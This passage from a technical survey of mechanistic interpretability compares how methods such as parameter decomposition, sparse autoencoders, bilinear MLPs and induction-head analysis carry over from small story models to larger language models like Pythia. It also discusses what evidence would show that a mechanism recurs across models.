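VPD doesn't decompose the embedding table, which holds about 39 million of the 67 million parameters. Chang and Bergen's experiment with random weights suggests that such tables can hold much of a model's bigram information.

VPD also has a problem similar to the one with Nguyen's N-gram rules, which he chose after seeing the model's prediction. VPD's importance network uses the original model's activations in all four layers, at later tokens as well as earlier ones, to estimate which parts matter. The original model therefore has to be run before the decomposition can select its 205 parts. The ablation tests make lucky matches far less likely than they were for the N-gram rules, but the estimates still don't explain why the model needs a certain part on one token and not on the next.

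A list of important parts also doesn't show how they work together. The team draws graphs of how strongly each part influences later ones on a given text and has used them to study how the model chooses pronouns and closes brackets. These graphs don't contain the function that connects the parts, so a graph might show that one part strongly affects another but not what would happen if the first were twice as active. That depends on the MLP neurons, which respond nonlinearly to the sum of many parts, and the team has only preliminary results on those interactions.

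A full explanation would also have to say what each of nearly 10,000 parts does. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 1,660 hours, most of a working year. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write the labels. To check whether the parts respond to coherent kinds of text, they also gave a language model sets of five examples, four that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as features from older methods, provided that the team ignored importance values below 0.1. Knowing which words a part responds to doesn't explain what it does with them, though. The automatic labels also missed some patterns. For example, they didn't mention that a few parts respond mainly to a token's position near the start of the text.

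Editing the model tests a label more directly. One part in the third layer's MLP matters when the model is about to complete an emoticon such as a colon and bracket. The researchers changed the part's output vector to favour the letter "o", and the model began to write surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more in other text. The team chose this part because it seemed to do nothing else, so the result shows only that some labels are accurate enough to use. A label also proved useful in *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same decomposition, where results improved once the project trained only the part whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

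VPD may also be poorly suited to mechanisms that a model uses all the time. A commenter raised this concern on the announcement post, also titled *Interpreting language model parameters*, and suggested that the circuits people most want to understand in large models could be active on many tokens. The reply was that VPD can find parts that are active this often, including two that make attention heads attend to the previous token and are important almost everywhere. But it would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

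### Complete explanations of simpler targets

Much simpler behaviour can be explained almost completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced VPD's predecessor, which removes parts at random but has no adversarial test. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied that method to an algorithmic toy model with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. In every sequence, a special token appears at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance.

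The decomposition contains 16 parts. Five of the six matrices have one part each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, has 11, probably because one direction isn't enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens. When the decomposed model uses each part only as much as its importance value requires, its predictions diverge from the original's by 0.0001. The first layer's attention pattern differs noticeably from the original, with a divergence of 0.385. Much of that pattern may have no effect on the answer, but the parts still reproduce the output more exactly than the steps leading to it.

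Christensen and Smith also tried the method on GPT-2 small, which was trained on natural text. To make the task manageable, they used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts, about 1% of the model by their count. When they suppressed the direction for "Woods" in the first layer's MLP, the model became much less likely to answer "golf". It could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, so this direction seems to connect the player to the sport but not the sport to the player.

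These 96 parts account for only two sentences. Narrowing the target to so little text also leaves most of the parts unneeded, and training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that the original model never had. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new parts had to work with original ones. This makes an invented circuit less likely, but nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so the result can't be checked against it.

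### Dictionaries of features in story models

In story models, researchers have mostly tried to explain activations instead of weights. *TinyModel* is a story model made for this kind of work, with four layers and 44 million parameters. It leaves out the normalising steps found in most transformers and comes with SAEs for the attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace the MLP with a wider layer in which few features are active at once. The documentation doesn't report how well TinyModel predicts text with these replacements in place, so the share of the model they explain is unknown.

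Even a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reproduces a model's activations well may learn the wrong features. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Nabeshima trained SAEs of increasing size on a four-layer story model. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. With 1,000 features, the equivalent feature often skipped the names Lily and Sue, which now had features of their own. In an SAE with 25,000 features, the closest match responded only to forms of "she".

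This happens because training pushes the SAE to keep few features active. Every "Lily" is also a female name, so the SAE can include "female" in its Lily feature and avoid activating a second one. Someone who looked only at the large dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't represent female names in general. Nabeshima's remedy trains the first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a longer list, and so on up to the whole dictionary. An early feature for female words then has to cover Lily too, because the later Lily feature isn't always included in the reconstruction. With this training, the 25,000-feature SAE has a feature whose activity correlates at 0.98 with the one in the small SAE. But it reconstructs activations only about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size, so more sensible features can come with less complete reconstruction.

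Larger dictionaries also give people more to interpret. *How polysemantic can one neuron be* uses an SAE with 32,768 features for a single MLP in a two-layer story model, more than three times the number of parts VPD uses for all four layers of the Pile model. VPD's total also seems to depend less on the researcher's choices. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting parts active at least once per million tokens, while the number of active transcoder features rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD's count also leveled off in a smaller model trained on SimpleStories, so this advantage isn't limited to natural text.

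When the team replaced all four MLPs in the Pile model at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods towards the same objective, although VPD still did better when the test differed from its training. So the choice between weights and activations doesn't determine how much of a model one can explain.

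### A circuit debugger for 216,000 parameters

Explaining an even smaller model is easier, but not trivial. One project built a "debugger" that draws the circuit behind any short prompt in a transformer with 216,000 parameters, four layers and a width of 64. The model was trained on the works of Shakespeare and processes text one character at a time. It is therefore neither a story model nor an algorithmic toy model, and its training text is too narrow for it to be a typical natural-text model.

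The debugger has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the embeddings and one after every layer, with about ten features active at each position. Replacing any one layer's activations with the SAE's version raises the loss by less than 0.05. To draw a circuit, the program removes features as long as the model's prediction stays within a divergence of 0.25 from the original. It replaces the removed features' values with values from similar places in the training text, which gives smaller circuits than setting them to zero. In one example with a three-character prompt, the circuit had 20 features instead of 59.

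Part of that reduction comes from the training text. If a name's first letters nearly always imply another feature, the program can leave that feature out and look it up in similar passages. This shortens the drawing, but the reader has to know about the missing feature, and the model still has to compute it. The program also resets the activations to their original values before it tests the next layer, so errors can't build up. The figures therefore measure how much of each layer the features reproduce for one prompt, and can't be added together to get a share of the whole model.

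VPD's developers object more generally to methods that search for the largest removable set of pieces. When they drew their own graphs, they found that adversarial removals mattered a great deal for identifying the right parts, and they suspect that many circuits found without such a test are unfaithful. The debugger has no adversarial test, but it did pass another kind of test. In a circuit that predicts the "ing" in "pleading", the features grouped "unknit" and "phoenix" with words ending in "-ing". The researchers predicted that the model would misspell both words with that ending, and it did. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the features play the role the researchers attributed to them, even if the rest of the circuit is incomplete.

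### Reading the weights directly

All of these methods need to run the model on text. An alternative is to build the model so that people can read its MLPs from the weights. In an ordinary MLP, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs, which makes it hard to say from the weights alone how any two inputs will interact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a version that multiplies two sums together instead:

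$$\text{MLP}(x)=P\big[(Ax)\odot(Bx)\big],$$

where $A$, $B$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output in any chosen direction is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write as $x^{\top}Qx$ for a symmetric matrix $Q$. Standard linear algebra turns this into

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i \lambda_i (e_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where the $e_i$ are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of $Q$) and the $\lambda_i$ are their weights (the eigenvalues). This is exact for every possible input. If only a few of the $\lambda_i$ are large, a few directions explain most of what the MLP does to that output.

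In a six-layer story model, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit for negation. If the story so far points towards a word like "bad", the appearance of "not" should make "good" more likely. An SAE feature in the MLP's output has this effect. Its $Q$ has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66). The reason for the pair becomes clear in a slightly idealised version. Let $s$ be the strength of the negative sentiment in the input and $n$ the strength of the negation. If the two directions respond to the sum and the difference of these, and the eigenvalues are $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, the output is

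$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(s+n)^2-\frac{\lambda}{2}(s-n)^2=2\lambda sn.$$

The product is zero unless both sentiment and negation are present, so the layer computes something close to a logical "and".

The two directions alone predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. On inputs where the feature is active, the correlation is 0.76, which corresponds to a little under 60% of the variation. The researchers say they picked this circuit because it was a good example. It covers one feature in one layer, and as they present it, it doesn't include the attention heads that bring the information together.

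Reading the weights also depends somewhat on data, because someone has to choose which output directions to examine. In a deep model, Pearce and colleagues take them from SAEs, which need text for training and can miss features in the ways Nabeshima describes. A one-layer model avoids this problem because its unembedding table already supplies a meaningful direction for every token. Finke and colleagues used these directions in their one-layer, 8-million-parameter story models, whose weights contain rules such as "three" and "little" leading to "pigs". To compare datasets, they set the attention layer aside, which reduced the rules to bigrams, and examined only the strongest. Many of these join the pieces of a word, such as "decor" and "ations". This is an exact reading of the model's simplest component, but it omits everything that depends on more than one position.

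The method works only on models with bilinear MLPs, so it can't be applied to Pythia, GPT-2 or the released TinyStories models. Bilinear MLPs perform nearly as well as standard ones, however. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear MLPs reached the same loss as a standard design when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data.

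### Do the methods work on larger models?

A method can be useful in a larger model even if none of the mechanisms it found in the small one exist there. Transcoders, for example, work on models much larger than story models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters performed at least as well as SAEs.

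VPD's developers got its adversarial training to work on toy models and a SimpleStories model before they applied it to a model trained on the Pile. Their post describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the amount of computation it needs may be a serious obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and VPD co-developer Sharkey write that decomposing large models requires vast compute. To reduce the computation, their version explains only selected inputs and puts everything else into one large component that it doesn't try to interpret. In a four-layer model trained on the Pile, it extracted the part that handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. In a 12-layer model, also trained on the Pile, it let them remove or alter memorised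 passages with very little effect on other text.

The analysis of bilinear MLPs is the best-documented case of a method carrying over from a story model to larger models trained on ordinary text. Pearce and colleagues ran the same test on the six-layer story model and on two models with 12 and 16 layers trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They took the features that an SAE found in the MLP's output about two thirds of the way through each model, and measured how well the top few directions predicted each feature's activity when it was active. The average correlation was around 0.65 with one direction, and most features were above 0.75 with two.

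A correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained, and the test covers one layer per model. The result also depends on how the SAE is trained, since longer training greatly improved the correlations but hardly changed the SAE's other scores. The test measures how simply an MLP computes its features, whatever those features are, so the FineWeb models could pass it without having a negation circuit.

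## What would count as the same mechanism in a larger model?

A researcher who looked in Pythia for the story model's negation circuit and announced that it recurs there could mean any of five things. Each needs different evidence:

| What recurs | What this means for negation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | When the text points towards "bad", adding "not" makes "good" more likely | Compare the two models' predictions |
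| Feature | A direction in Pythia's activations responds to negation combined with negative sentiment | Compare the texts that activate it |
| Type of component | An MLP computes the feature, not an attention head | Find where the feature first appears |
| Algorithm | The MLP multiplies the strength of the negation by the strength of the sentiment | Vary the two inputs separately and measure the output |
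| Causal role | Without the feature, "not" stops having this effect and little else changes | Suppress the feature in both models and compare the results |

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Two models can both handle "not" correctly because they learned the same word statistics. A direction can respond to exactly the right text without affecting the prediction. Ablating a component can show that the model depends on it without showing what it computes. "Counterpart" here therefore means a mechanism in a larger model that does the same job in the same way, where interventions, and not just a resemblance, support the match.

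### Two networks that add differently

Modular addition is a clear example of how networks can behave alike but work differently, because researchers can write down the whole algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These are algorithmic toy models, so they show that such differences are possible but not that they occur in language models.

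The paper compares two networks in detail. Both learn the task, and both embed the numbers around a circle, giving the number $a$ the vector $E_a=(\cos wa,\sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. One network then adds the two angles, as a clock hand moves from 10 to 1 when three hours pass. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which the network's attention layer makes possible. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock.

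The other network has constant attention weights, so it can't multiply in this way. It averages the two vectors instead, which gives

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the sum $a+b$ determines which line. The network works out the answer from the line, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza because the lines divide the circle into slices. Its weakness is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the numbers get closer to being opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, but so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

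$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each network has several circles, with different values of $w$. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network 100%. So the two networks share a behaviour and a feature, but they differ in the component that does most of the computation, in the algorithm, and in their response to the same intervention. Other networks that learned the task don't share the circle, because they arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

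Later work disputes how deep this difference goes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that the different architectures all compute the same geometric map and differ only in the intermediate steps.

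Both descriptions could be right, since they differ in level of detail, but only the more detailed one predicts which sums the Pizza network will get wrong when it has a single circle. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal rule. It defines an interpretation's implementations as the ways of setting a network's weights that fit the interpretation, and it counts two interpretations as equivalent if and only if their implementations are equivalent. It also notes that a more compressed interpretation has more implementations. A vague enough description will fit both a story model and Pythia, so anyone who claims that a mechanism recurs should specify the level of detail.

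### Trott's axes of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding from one model to another. Interpretability researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, but usually want to draw conclusions about models in general. The field has no agreed way to determine which other models a finding should apply to.

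In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M are "noun phrase heads", which connect adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from a new random start, there would be no reason to expect the same two heads to have this function. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs and two heads could swap weights without changing the model's predictions. The layer number does indicate a position in the model, but it doesn't carry over directly to models of other sizes. Layer 4 is two thirds of the way through Pythia-14M but only a sixth of the way through Pythia-1.4B.

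Trott suggests five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- **Functional:** they meet the same functional criteria. For example, knocking out each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they occur at a similar depth, counted either in layers or as a fraction of the whole network.
- **Relational:** they interact with similar components. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
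- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers function the minimum requirement and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other axes make a match more convincing and help describe how two mechanisms with the same function differ, but none of them is the algorithm itself. Removing either the Clock or the Pizza would stop its network from adding, so both would pass a crude functional test. The functional criteria therefore have to be detailed enough to distinguish them.

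Trott tried out the axes on previous-token heads in nine copies each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 points in training. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the previous token, measured on ten English stories. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. It appeared slightly earlier in the larger models and reached a higher peak. The position of the heads was less regular. Even among copies of Pythia-14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

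The curves for two copies of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for two different sizes 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence of matching timing than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott measured only attention, without ablating any heads, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what the heads do. The timing will be harder to compare with story models, because a model would have to go through TinyStories more than four times to see 2 billion tokens.

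### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A functional test can also give a misleading match if the component matters for every task, because removing it would damage the chosen task in both models and every other task as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this problem in five models trained on natural text, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They examined whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that they differ from the circuits for other tasks.

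Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with altered versions that had different answers. They estimated how much the correct answer's probability would change if they replaced the activation of a part of the model on one version with its activation on the other. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for that prompt, and the circuit for the task consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

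If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the circuit for the task, the measure of consistency is

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure how specific a circuit is to its task, Li and Subramani set the circuit's activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new prompts. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. For example, if accuracy on addition fell by 60 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 55 points without one of the others (invented numbers), the specificity gap would be 5 points.

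They did all this with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and again with single MLP neurons, using two methods of estimating importance called EAP-IG and RelP:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific, and using neurons instead makes them specific but very inconsistent. SAE features, which the team tried only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. However, removing the neuron circuit for identifying the recipient had no effect on that task. Components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit were also an exception, because they were fairly specific. Removing them eliminated 95%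 of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. A four-layer story model has only four MLPs, so most of its circuits will probably include some of them, and finding that Pythia also uses MLPs for the same task would be very weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. A better test would include a second, unrelated task. Removing the proposed counterparts should impair performance on the first task in both models and leave performance on the second mostly unchanged.

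The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Someone who used EAP-IG on a story model and RelP on Pythia could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models.

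### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap between circuits can be equally misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. They varied how common the words were in the Pile and extracted 75 circuits in total, each a set of connections between components.

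In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words from different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits for the same frequency range, extracted with fresh samples of words, had an overlap of only 0.39. In all five models, these circuits' accuracy on each other's test prompts was 99% to 102% of their accuracy on their own. The search seems to pick one of many sets of connections that would work, so the low overlap between frequency ranges is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

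Makou and colleagues also inserted the activations at the last word of one prompt into another prompt whose words came from a different frequency range. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests correctly told them apart.

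These experiments compare circuits within one model, where the connections and activations correspond. A story model and Pythia have different numbers of layers and different widths, so a researcher can't run one model's circuit directly in the other. They would have to make equivalent changes to both models and compare the effects.

The test of a circuit also has to be equally strict in both models. A common, looser test keeps every output of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues used this test on the connections shared by all their circuits, it raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in the larger Pythia-1.4B.

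### What else changes between a story model and Pythia

Even a well-supported mismatch leaves its cause open. Apart from the training text and the number of parameters, four differences could create or remove a mechanism:

- **Depth.** Some mechanisms need several layers because one step uses the result of another. Eldan and Li trained story models of width 64 with 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, and their marks for consistency were 2.41, 3.77, 4.45 and 4.75. Pythia's depth doesn't always increase with its size: Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1B has 16. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing them changes mainly the width.
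- **Vocabulary.** The SimpleStories vocabulary is less than a tenth the size of Pythia's. A word that is a single token for Pythia may be several for a SimpleStories model, which then needs a way to join the pieces.
- **Architecture.** In TinyStories-33M, each layer's MLP can use what that layer's attention heads have just brought over. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP of a layer side by side, so its MLP has to wait until the next layer. The same two-step mechanism could therefore take one layer in the story model and two in Pythia.
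- **Length of training.** A mechanism may be missing because it hasn't formed yet, or because the model has gone over the same stories so often that it has started to memorise them.

### Separating size from data

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the training text from the effect of size. It uses small and large models trained on stories, and small and large models trained on ordinary text, with everything else as similar as possible. It also needs a score that is comparable across all four groups. One option is to ablate the candidate mechanism, measure how much accuracy drops on a task that every model can do, and subtract the drop from ablating random components of the same type. The test prompts should be simple stories, because the story models can't handle much else.

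These scores are invented:

| | Trained on stories | Trained on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 40 |
| Large model | 50 | 10 |

A researcher who had only the small story model and the large ordinary-text model would see the score drop from 60 to 10 and couldn't explain it. The other two models, a small one trained on ordinary text and a large one trained on stories, help explain the drop. Switching from stories to ordinary text lowers the score by 20 points in small models and 40 in large ones. Increasing the size lowers it by 10 points in models trained on stories and 30 in models trained on ordinary text.

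The effect of size depends on the training text, which statisticians call an interaction. If $y$ is the score, the size of the interaction is

$$(y_{\text{large, ordinary}}-y_{\text{small, ordinary}})-(y_{\text{large, stories}}-y_{\text{small, stories}})=(10-40)-(50-60)=-20.$$

With no interaction, the large ordinary-text model would have scored 30, with 20 points of the drop from 60 due to the text and 10 due to the size. The interaction adds a further 20-point drop when the model is both large and trained on ordinary text, so there is no single correct way to divide the total drop of 50. Changing the text first attributes 20 points to the text, while changing the size first attributes 40 to it.

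Random variation between copies of a model can easily produce a false interaction. If the scores of independently trained copies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and there are $n$ copies in each cell, the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma=10$, one copy per cell gives a standard deviation of 20 points, as large as the interaction itself, and nine copies per cell give about 7.

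Low scores are harder to interpret in large models, because a model that has the mechanism could still score low if it also has a backup. Makou and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which other heads compensated after researchers ablated an important one. Ablating the likely backups at the same time would help to distinguish compensation from a real absence of the mechanism.

Nguyen's comparison of model sizes on TinyStories and Wikipedia is effectively a version of this design, scored by the match to N-gram rules. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction between text and size was only 0.9 points, so their effects on this measure are almost separate.

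### Existing models for the four cells

Researchers have trained a model close to each cell, although not as a matched set:

| Cell | Model | Training text | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, stories | TinyStories-33M (68M in total) | TinyStories | Yes |
| Small, ordinary text | The 67M model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed | Part of the Pile | Probably |
| Large, stories | Nguyen's 1.4B model | Ten passes over TinyStories | No release announced |
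| Large, ordinary text | Pythia-1.4B | About 300 billion tokens from the Pile | Yes, with snapshots from training |

The two small models are the best-matched pair. They have the same depth and width and similar vocabulary sizes, so they differ mainly in their training text, although their tokenizers and training schedules also differ. A hackathon project fine-tuned parts of the 67M model, which suggests that people outside the original team can get its weights. Pythia-70M is a public alternative, but its depth and width don't match.

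The large models match less well. Ten passes over TinyStories come to about 4.8 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of what Pythia-1.4B was trained on, and by the end Nguyen's model was memorising the stories. Nguyen also trained a 1.4B model for a single pass, which avoided most of this repetition but used only a tenth as much text. Nguyen's paper announces the release of the datasets and N-gram statistics but not the models, so anyone who wants to ablate a large story model will probably have to train one. Pythia-1.4B also differs from the 67M model in depth (24 layers rather than 4), width (2,048 rather than 768), architectural details and amount of training.

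A cleaner experiment would train the models in all four cells with the same tokenizer and type of architecture, using a sample of the Pile as long as TinyStories and the same number of passes over each dataset. The large models would take most of the compute, especially if several copies of each were trained.

Without a large story model, researchers can still use the other three cells to find where a mechanism weakens between the tiny story model and Pythia. In the invented example, the score drops 20 points with the switch to ordinary text and another 30 with the increase in size. But researchers couldn't tell whether a large model trained on stories would have kept the mechanism.

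## Which kinds of attention head recur in larger models?

Attention heads are probably the easiest parts of a transformer to compare across models. Each head has an attention map, a grid showing how much weight each token gives to itself and to earlier tokens, and these maps have the same format in a story model as in a model with 12 billion parameters. Researchers have identified several types of head by what they attend to or what they output, and have reported some of these types in models of very different sizes. The evidence ranges from inspecting a single map to ablations with controls.

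### Heads in a one-layer story model

Eldan and Li drew attention maps for a one-layer story model with a width of 1,024 and 16 heads, using one short passage partly written by the model. In several heads, each token attended to the token a fixed number of places back, and that number differed from head to head.

In three other heads, attention depended on the content of the story. In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana"; in another, they attended to "park"; and in the third, most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy". According to Eldan and Li, nearby words are enough to predict a comma or an "and", while the next noun or name depends on the people and things in the story, which may have been mentioned several sentences earlier.

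This is plausible, but it rests on one model and one passage, and Eldan and Li call it preliminary. They didn't ablate any of the heads, and attention maps alone can't show which heads determine the next word. In the "banana" head, for example, even the word "the" in "the park" attends to "banana", yet the model writes "park" next. Something else in the network must have outweighed this head, perhaps the head that attends to "park".

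Fixed-distance attention also occurs in models trained on natural text, as in the previous-token heads that Trott measured in Pythia. It is less clear whether the heads that attend to words like "banana" and "park" recur. They may be examples of something general, such as attention to the main topic, or they may exist because the stories in TinyStories nearly always have one or two characters and an object.

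### How an induction head works

The induction head is the best-studied type. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given "Pip ate figs. Pip", with each word a single token, the pair makes "ate" more likely to come next.

To see how, one needs to know how a head sets its attention weights. It computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The steps are then:

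1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "ate", it adds a vector that records the preceding token, "Pip".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "ate" from this record, so the key represents "the token before this one was Pip".
3. At the second "Pip", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "ate", so the head attends there.
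4. The head copies the identity of the attended token and raises the score of "ate" as the next token.

These steps work for any tokens, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. This separates induction from the N-gram rules that account for so many of a story model's predictions. Induction can also make some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models get worse at predicting "Potter" there once they have learned induction.

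The procedure normally needs two layers because of the second step. The key at "ate" has to contain information about "Pip", and in the first layer it can only depend on "ate" itself. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it,

$$k_j' = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the mixing weight $m$ between 0 and 1. With this "smeared" key, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

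In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another induction mechanism, in which the earlier head attends to the previous "Pip" and copies its position instead of its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This requires a model that adds a position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does. The TinyStories models use GPT-Neo, a similar architecture that also adds these vectors, but Pythia encodes position inside the attention heads. Induction heads in TinyStories-33M and Pythia could therefore behave identically on every test of copying and still use different algorithms.

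### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021. They studied models with attention heads but no MLPs, trained on ordinary text, and found induction heads in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer ones. The models were simple enough for the researchers to work out from the weights how an induction head operates.

The 2022 paper covers 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and large ones with up to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues could not feasibly read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

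"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The paper measures this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rises abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stays there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads form during this rise.

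In both small and large models, induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but this timing could have another cause. At that point in training, a model may be learning to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful combinations. Larger models have more room for such combinations. They could also rely on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task implied by a prompt's examples. The timing is also only approximate for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had just 15 snapshots from training.

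Ablation is better evidence, and they carried out more than 50,000 head ablations, all in the small models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
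| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

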